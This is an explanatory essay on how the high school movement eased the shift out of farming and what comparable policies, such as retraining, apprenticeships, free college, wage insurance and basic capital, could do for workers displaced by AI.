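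Farm work became more valuable during the First World War. By 1919, cotton sold for about four times its prewar price, and farm wages were 2.3 times their prewar level. *Skill Formation, Child Labor, and the Schooling Consequences*, by Jaworski, Kitchens and Rodgers, examines how this boom affected schooling. It combines the crops each county grew in 1910 with later prices to measure how much the boom raised local farm revenue, then follows farm children to the 1940 census to see how much schooling they had completed.

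Enrollment fell sharply in 1919 and 1920, and it fell more in counties with a larger boom. A doubling of local crop revenue when children were 11 to 14 reduced their eventual schooling by 0.27 to 0.47 years, mostly at the high school level. Boys lost more schooling than girls, and Black boys lost the most. The boom raised w₁ in the family's rule.

The same reasoning partly supports the popular claim. If higher farm wages keep teenagers out of school, a lack of farm work should send some of them back. Something similar happened in the 1930s, when the Depression closed off jobs for the young and the industrial Middle Atlantic states caught up with the leading states in high school graduation. Displacement may therefore have increased schooling by reducing what teenagers could earn instead, without policymakers deciding to prepare them for new work. The direct evidence on farm machinery is inconclusive,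 because Eisner and French disagree about whether farm boys got more or less schooling where machinery spread.

### What schools did for farm children

The best evidence that high schools changed people's working lives comes from Doxey and colleagues. They compared children in towns that opened a high school before 1909 with children of the same age who lived more than three miles from one, usually in the same county. They used linked census records to follow both groups into adulthood. If some other change in the town were responsible, it should also have affected people who were already too old for high school when it opened, but their outcomes show no such pattern.

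Two decades after a high school opened, attendance among 17- and 18-year-olds was about 10 percentage points higher. In their twenties, women who had grown up near a high school were about 4 points more likely to be clerks, and men about 2 points. Both were also more likely to enter professional work, which for women mostly meant teaching. The jobs women held in their twenties paid 15 to 20 percent more when women without a job are included, but much of this gain faded in their thirties as many married and stopped working.

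These kinds of jobs grew as farming shrank, so the finding supports part of the popular claim. But the gains went mainly to children whose families were already better off. Doxey and colleagues found no average effect on Black children's school attendance or later jobs. The records may not show benefits to the few Black children who could enroll, since many high schools were segregated. The study also covers town children more than farm children, because it counts a child as having access only if he lived within half a mile of a place with a high school.

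Some economists give schooling a larger role in the decline of farming itself. In a model by Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman, nonfarm skills become easier to learn over time, so more young people choose to leave farming. Farm workers become scarcer, and their pay rises relative to other workers' pay. If farms had simply needed fewer people, farm workers' relative pay should have fallen. In the model, both easier training and better farm technology move workers out of farming.

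The model fits the case of a farmer's daughter who learned bookkeeping because the town now had a free school, but it fits the cotton fields of the 1950s badly, because pay for picking fell there as the machines arrived. In Porzio and colleagues' worldwide estimates, only about a tenth of the decline in farming came from growth in skills that was not itself a response to that decline.

Helping children leave farming is also different from retraining, which teaches adults who have lost or may lose their work the skills for a different occupation. A farmhand who was 40 in 1930 had turned 14 in 1904, before the high school movement began. If a tractor replaced him, the new high school in town could help his children and perhaps reduce the competition for manual work, but it was not built to teach him. Even the part-time "continuation schools" that many states set up around the First World War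 were for teenagers who had left school to work, and who usually attended for four to eight hours a week.

The G.I. Bill of 1944 paid for large numbers of adults to study, but they qualified through war service, whether or not they had lost a job. Goldin and Katz argue that the bill could take effect at once only because so many young Americans had already finished high school.

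## Whether workers displaced by AI have an equivalent

Although high schools did not retrain adults, the high school movement is a useful standard for judging what could help workers displaced by AI. By 1940 most teenagers were enrolled. Graduates earned visibly more, employers wanted people who could type or read a blueprint, local taxpayers paid year after year, and the skills stayed in use for decades. An equivalent today should also be open to nearly everyone, raise pay visibly, teach lasting skills that employers want, and have steady public funding.

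### Retraining adults

The federal government already pays for retraining, mainly through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, but few workers get it. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of about 1.6 million spells of training from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 130,000 a year. In a labor force of about 170 million, that is fewer than one worker in a thousand each year.

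The effect of training on pay is hard to measure because people who sign up are often more determined than people who don't, and many enroll just after an unusually bad year, when their earnings would have partly recovered anyway. Randomized trials deal with both problems by offering places by lottery. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a review of 56 such trials by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, one of its own economists. According to Anthropic, for every 100 people offered training, two or three more had jobs, and earnings rose by about $1,000 a year per person offered a place, at a cost of about $13,000 each. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, gives the earnings gain in the full report as $800 and the average program length as six months.

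For someone earning $30,000, an extra $1,000 from retraining is a raise of about 3 percent. In Iowa in 1915, each year of high school was associated with about 12 percent higher earnings. The comparison is a little unfair to retraining, because the retraining average includes people who never took up the offer and the Iowa figure did not come from a trial. The government recovers more than half of what it spends on retraining through extra taxes and lower benefits, and the programs roughly break even overall. But a program can be worth funding and still be far too weak to replace a lost career. "It seems doubtful that we currently have programs capable of meeting the moment," Roodman and Massenkoff write. Their pessimism is easier to believe because an AI company has an obvious reason to hope that retraining works.

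The exceptions are a few sector programs, which train people for one local industry with help from its employers. Some have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and Roodman and Massenkoff single out Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas. These programs pass the tests on pay and employer demand but do badly on access, because they screen applicants intensively and their results may not carry over to people who would fail the screen. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because relationships with employers take years to build.

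Evaluators disagree about even the best-known programs. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that rates evaluations, credited Project QUEST and Year Up with only one or two benefits each and found zero or negative effects on most other measures. A reply published by Brookings argues that some of the Clearinghouse's rules are arbitrary and that it left out newer, more favorable follow-ups. If the reply is right, the original programs work, but others would still have to reproduce them.

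Hyman and colleagues report much larger gains for workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks:

| Training | How researchers measured the effect | Extra earnings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average US program | Randomized trials | $800 to $1,000 |
| A few of the best sector programs | Randomized trials | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Federal training, AI-exposed workers, before 2020 | Comparison with similar jobseekers | about $4,000 |
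| Federal training, AI-exposed workers, 2022–24 | Comparison with similar jobseekers | about $12,000 |

The federal figures are quarterly estimates multiplied by four, taken from a revised version of the paper. Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who sought help from the same system but received only job search assistance. A gain of $12,000 would be larger than those from the best sector programs, which is hard to believe for an ordinary federal course. Matching people on their records can't fully adjust for motivation, so the trials deserve more weight.

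In the first version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came from the most recent years, when labor markets were tightest. They suggest that training matters more when firms have to look harder for staff. This is worrying because a wave of layoffs caused by AI would make staff easier to find.

Researchers also disagree about how trainees benefit. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), which analyzes 23 million federal records from 2017 to 2023, reports that the programs rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many participants went back to their old field, and some of their pay gains may have been recovery from a bad year. Both findings could be right, because this study measures how routine a job is, which captures older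 kinds of automation better than AI. In an interview published by Harvard University (2025), one of Hyman's coauthors named customer service representatives and office clerks among the most AI-exposed trainees, and movers and packagers among the least. A clerk who became a packager would therefore be less exposed to AI but possibly more exposed to robots.

The closest American precedent for a program specifically for displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which lawmakers created more than 60 years ago for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It combined training with income support, relocation allowances and help with job search. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Fortune (2026) reported that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, blamed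 rules that "made it too hard to get the benefits." Roodman and Massenkoff found limited evidence on whether the program works, but they think the approach is worth considering for people who can show that they lost their jobs to AI, because it gives them time to recover. Proving that may be difficult, because the cause is harder to trace when a company stops replacing people who leave its support desk than when a plant closes after a surge of imports.

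Many exposed workers could probably change jobs without a program. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well equipped their workers are to change jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter, 23.9 million score above the median. The other 10.8 million or so may not all be displaced, but training each of them once at $13,000 would cost about $140 billion, and the average gain in the trials was $1,000 a year or less.

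### Schools, colleges and company courses

Schools and colleges resemble the high school movement more closely than adult retraining does because they reach people before they start work, and governments have been expanding what they offer. A 2025 federal law extended Pell grants, the main federal aid for low-income college students, to job courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. This gives the courses a regular source of public money, but they are more like adult retraining than four years of high school.

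Free college is a better match. Tennessee has covered community college tuition for new high school graduates since 2015 and for most adults without a degree since 2018, so the program is publicly funded and widely accessible. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) reports that the extra pay of college graduates has stopped growing but remains historically high. It may not stay high. The article describes an experiment in which educated people did much better than less educated people on a workplace problem, but most of that advantage disappeared when both groups could use AI.

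France offers the best evidence that a country can still expand training quickly. The number of apprentices there more than doubled in five years, to a million. Most of the growth was in higher education, and the government heavily subsidized each apprentice. Apprenticeships meet the test of employer demand almost by definition, since each apprentice already has an employer. Fain describes this expansion in his account of a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser. Lipson considers apprenticeships one of the safest bets but warns that governments can end up paying for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that skills tied to one job can become obsolete.

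Companies are offering courses too, though mostly to their own customers and suppliers. Apple has opened a center in Houston where smaller businesses can learn advanced manufacturing for free, including quality control with machine learning. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) mentions the training the company gives to businesses that buy its models. A new nonprofit effort, RAISE US, has raised more than $500 million to help workers through the AI transition, but that figure doesn't show how many people have been trained. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) describes a proposed federal agency that would hire graduates for a few years so that their skills don't fade, and a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for a trust fund that technology companies would pay for.

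Company courses suit people who already work at a firm that is adopting AI. People the firm has just laid off cannot take them, so the courses fail the access test for displaced workers.

### Young workers and AI

Farming shrank largely because young people took up other work, and people entering the workforce also seem to be the first whose employment AI has affected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

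Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

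A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer is an entrant, not a displaced worker, and the harm to her depends on what she does instead. The growth in less exposed occupations suggests that some young people are finding other work, much as farmers' children did. But total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was about 2 percent lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older group had grown. The records don't show whether the missing young workers found jobs at other firms, stayed in school or stopped looking.

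AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their sample. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and by the same measure it was 15 percent in July 2025.

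Other research is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies that found similar drops in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Among the 2025 studies that the economist Lawrence Katz lists in a presentation, one found little effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark, and another found no effect on American employment. The slowdown in hiring looks real, and AI is plausibly part of the cause.

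If employers want fewer beginners, more education may not help. Lipson separates four possible problems: young people lack skills, they can't find the employers who want them, there are too few entry-level jobs, or young workers cost too much for what they produce. Training directly addresses only the first, and she warns that it can't by itself make up for a fall in entry-level hiring caused by AI. The farm child who learned bookkeeping in 1920 was entering a fast-growing field. He could also choose his path at 14, while a 22-year-old programmer has already spent years and a lot of money preparing for a job that has become harder to get.

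A further difficulty is that beginners learn by doing simple work. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that basic programming was the most valuable thing junior engineers had to offer and that AI now does it faster and more cheaply. Firms still need experienced people, who have to gain that experience somewhere. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, supervised placements like those for doctors, and new arrangements to fill the gap if it becomes widespread. That is a reasonable expectation, but it could take years, which is too long for people who need a first job now.

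### Whether new skills would last

A computer science degree takes four years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that in the same length of time AI models had gone from hardly being able to produce a line of code that made sense to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that there is a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss because AI broadly replicates human thinking. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to tasks that machines could not do. If AI can also take on the new tasks, perhaps as quickly as people can train for them, retraining will not protect workers for long. He does not treat this as certain, and he wants companies to look for ways to do more with their existing staff. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he predicted that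 AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Autor and Thompson think it is a mistake to assume that there is only so much new expertise for people to learn. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also show that automation can make a skill more valuable. Between 1980 and 2018, software took over the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job and the hard parts of an inventory clerk's:

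| Occupation | What software took over | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | up 39% | down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking and pricing | down 13% | up 175% |

Pay rose for the accounting clerks who remained, because their work became harder and fewer people could do it. The inventory job paid less because almost anyone could now do it, and more people did. Across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that wages rose by 18 percent when the expertise a job required went up by one standard deviation. This complicates retraining, because a government that moved every exposed worker into a new field would take some of them out of jobs whose pay was about to rise.

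Autor and Thompson's evidence is more reassuring about human work in general than about displaced workers. New expertise, they write, usually benefits different people from those whose skills have become obsolete. Few factory workers, for example, became programmers. They also accept that AI differs in an important way from older software, which could follow only rules that a programmer could write down. AI learns from examples, so it can acquire skills that people have but can't explain. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were briefly better than either alone, until computers improved so much that they no longer needed the human. They suspect that customer service is going the same way.

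Economists who reject the most pessimistic forecasts are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Someone who is 22 in 2026 will be 46 in 2050, with about 20 years of work left. Because even these economists are unsure about the second half of that person's career, no current program can show that it teaches skills that will last for decades.

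Katz, Goldin's coauthor, has also become more cautious about how much education can do. In his 2025 presentation, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, he attributes about 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 to rising returns to education, but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. More graduates would therefore have done less to reduce inequality in the later period, even before AI chatbots existed. In his account, factories made artisans' skills less valuable and increased demand for high school graduates. Computers then made routine office skills less valuable and increased demand for college graduates. He leaves open which expertise AI will erode, which it will strengthen, and what new expertise employers will want.

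### Wage insurance, income support and capital accounts

Wage insurance would help displaced workers without anyone having to guess which skills will last. It pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Someone who went from $60,000 to $45,000 could receive up to $15,000 a year, depending on the cap, for a limited time. Amodei supports it because it gives people a reason to start again in a new field when the first job there pays less. Research on an American program suggests that wage insurance gets more people back to work and pays for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic cites that result in its policy framework but adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

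Wage insurance helps only people who find another job, and it does nothing for a graduate who has never had a salary to insure. Unemployment insurance usually excludes her too. Anthropic proposes a monthly payment for new entrants who have searched for work without success and for displaced workers whose unemployment benefits have run out. Under its proposal, this payment and longer unemployment benefits would begin if unemployment reached about 10 percent. At that point, Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm.

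Anthropic doubts that retraining and job matching could restore full employment if AI became a substitute for most human work. It lists a universal basic income and taxes on AI use among the options if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, but has not yet endorsed any of them. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the company has also committed $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

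Autor and Thompson prefer to give people ownership, through what they call universal basic capital. Everyone would receive a stake in productive assets from birth and collect dividends from the machines that had replaced human labor. They argue that a basic income would need continuing political support for redistribution, while people who own assets have a lasting claim on what those assets earn. Anthropic wants to extend the federal government's new investment accounts for children to young adults and exposed workers, and to let people use the money for retraining or moving. But it concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for jobs that disappear soon. A baby's account opened in 2026 would have 18 years to grow before adulthood, but a 50-year-old clerk's would hold very little if she lost her job in 2028.
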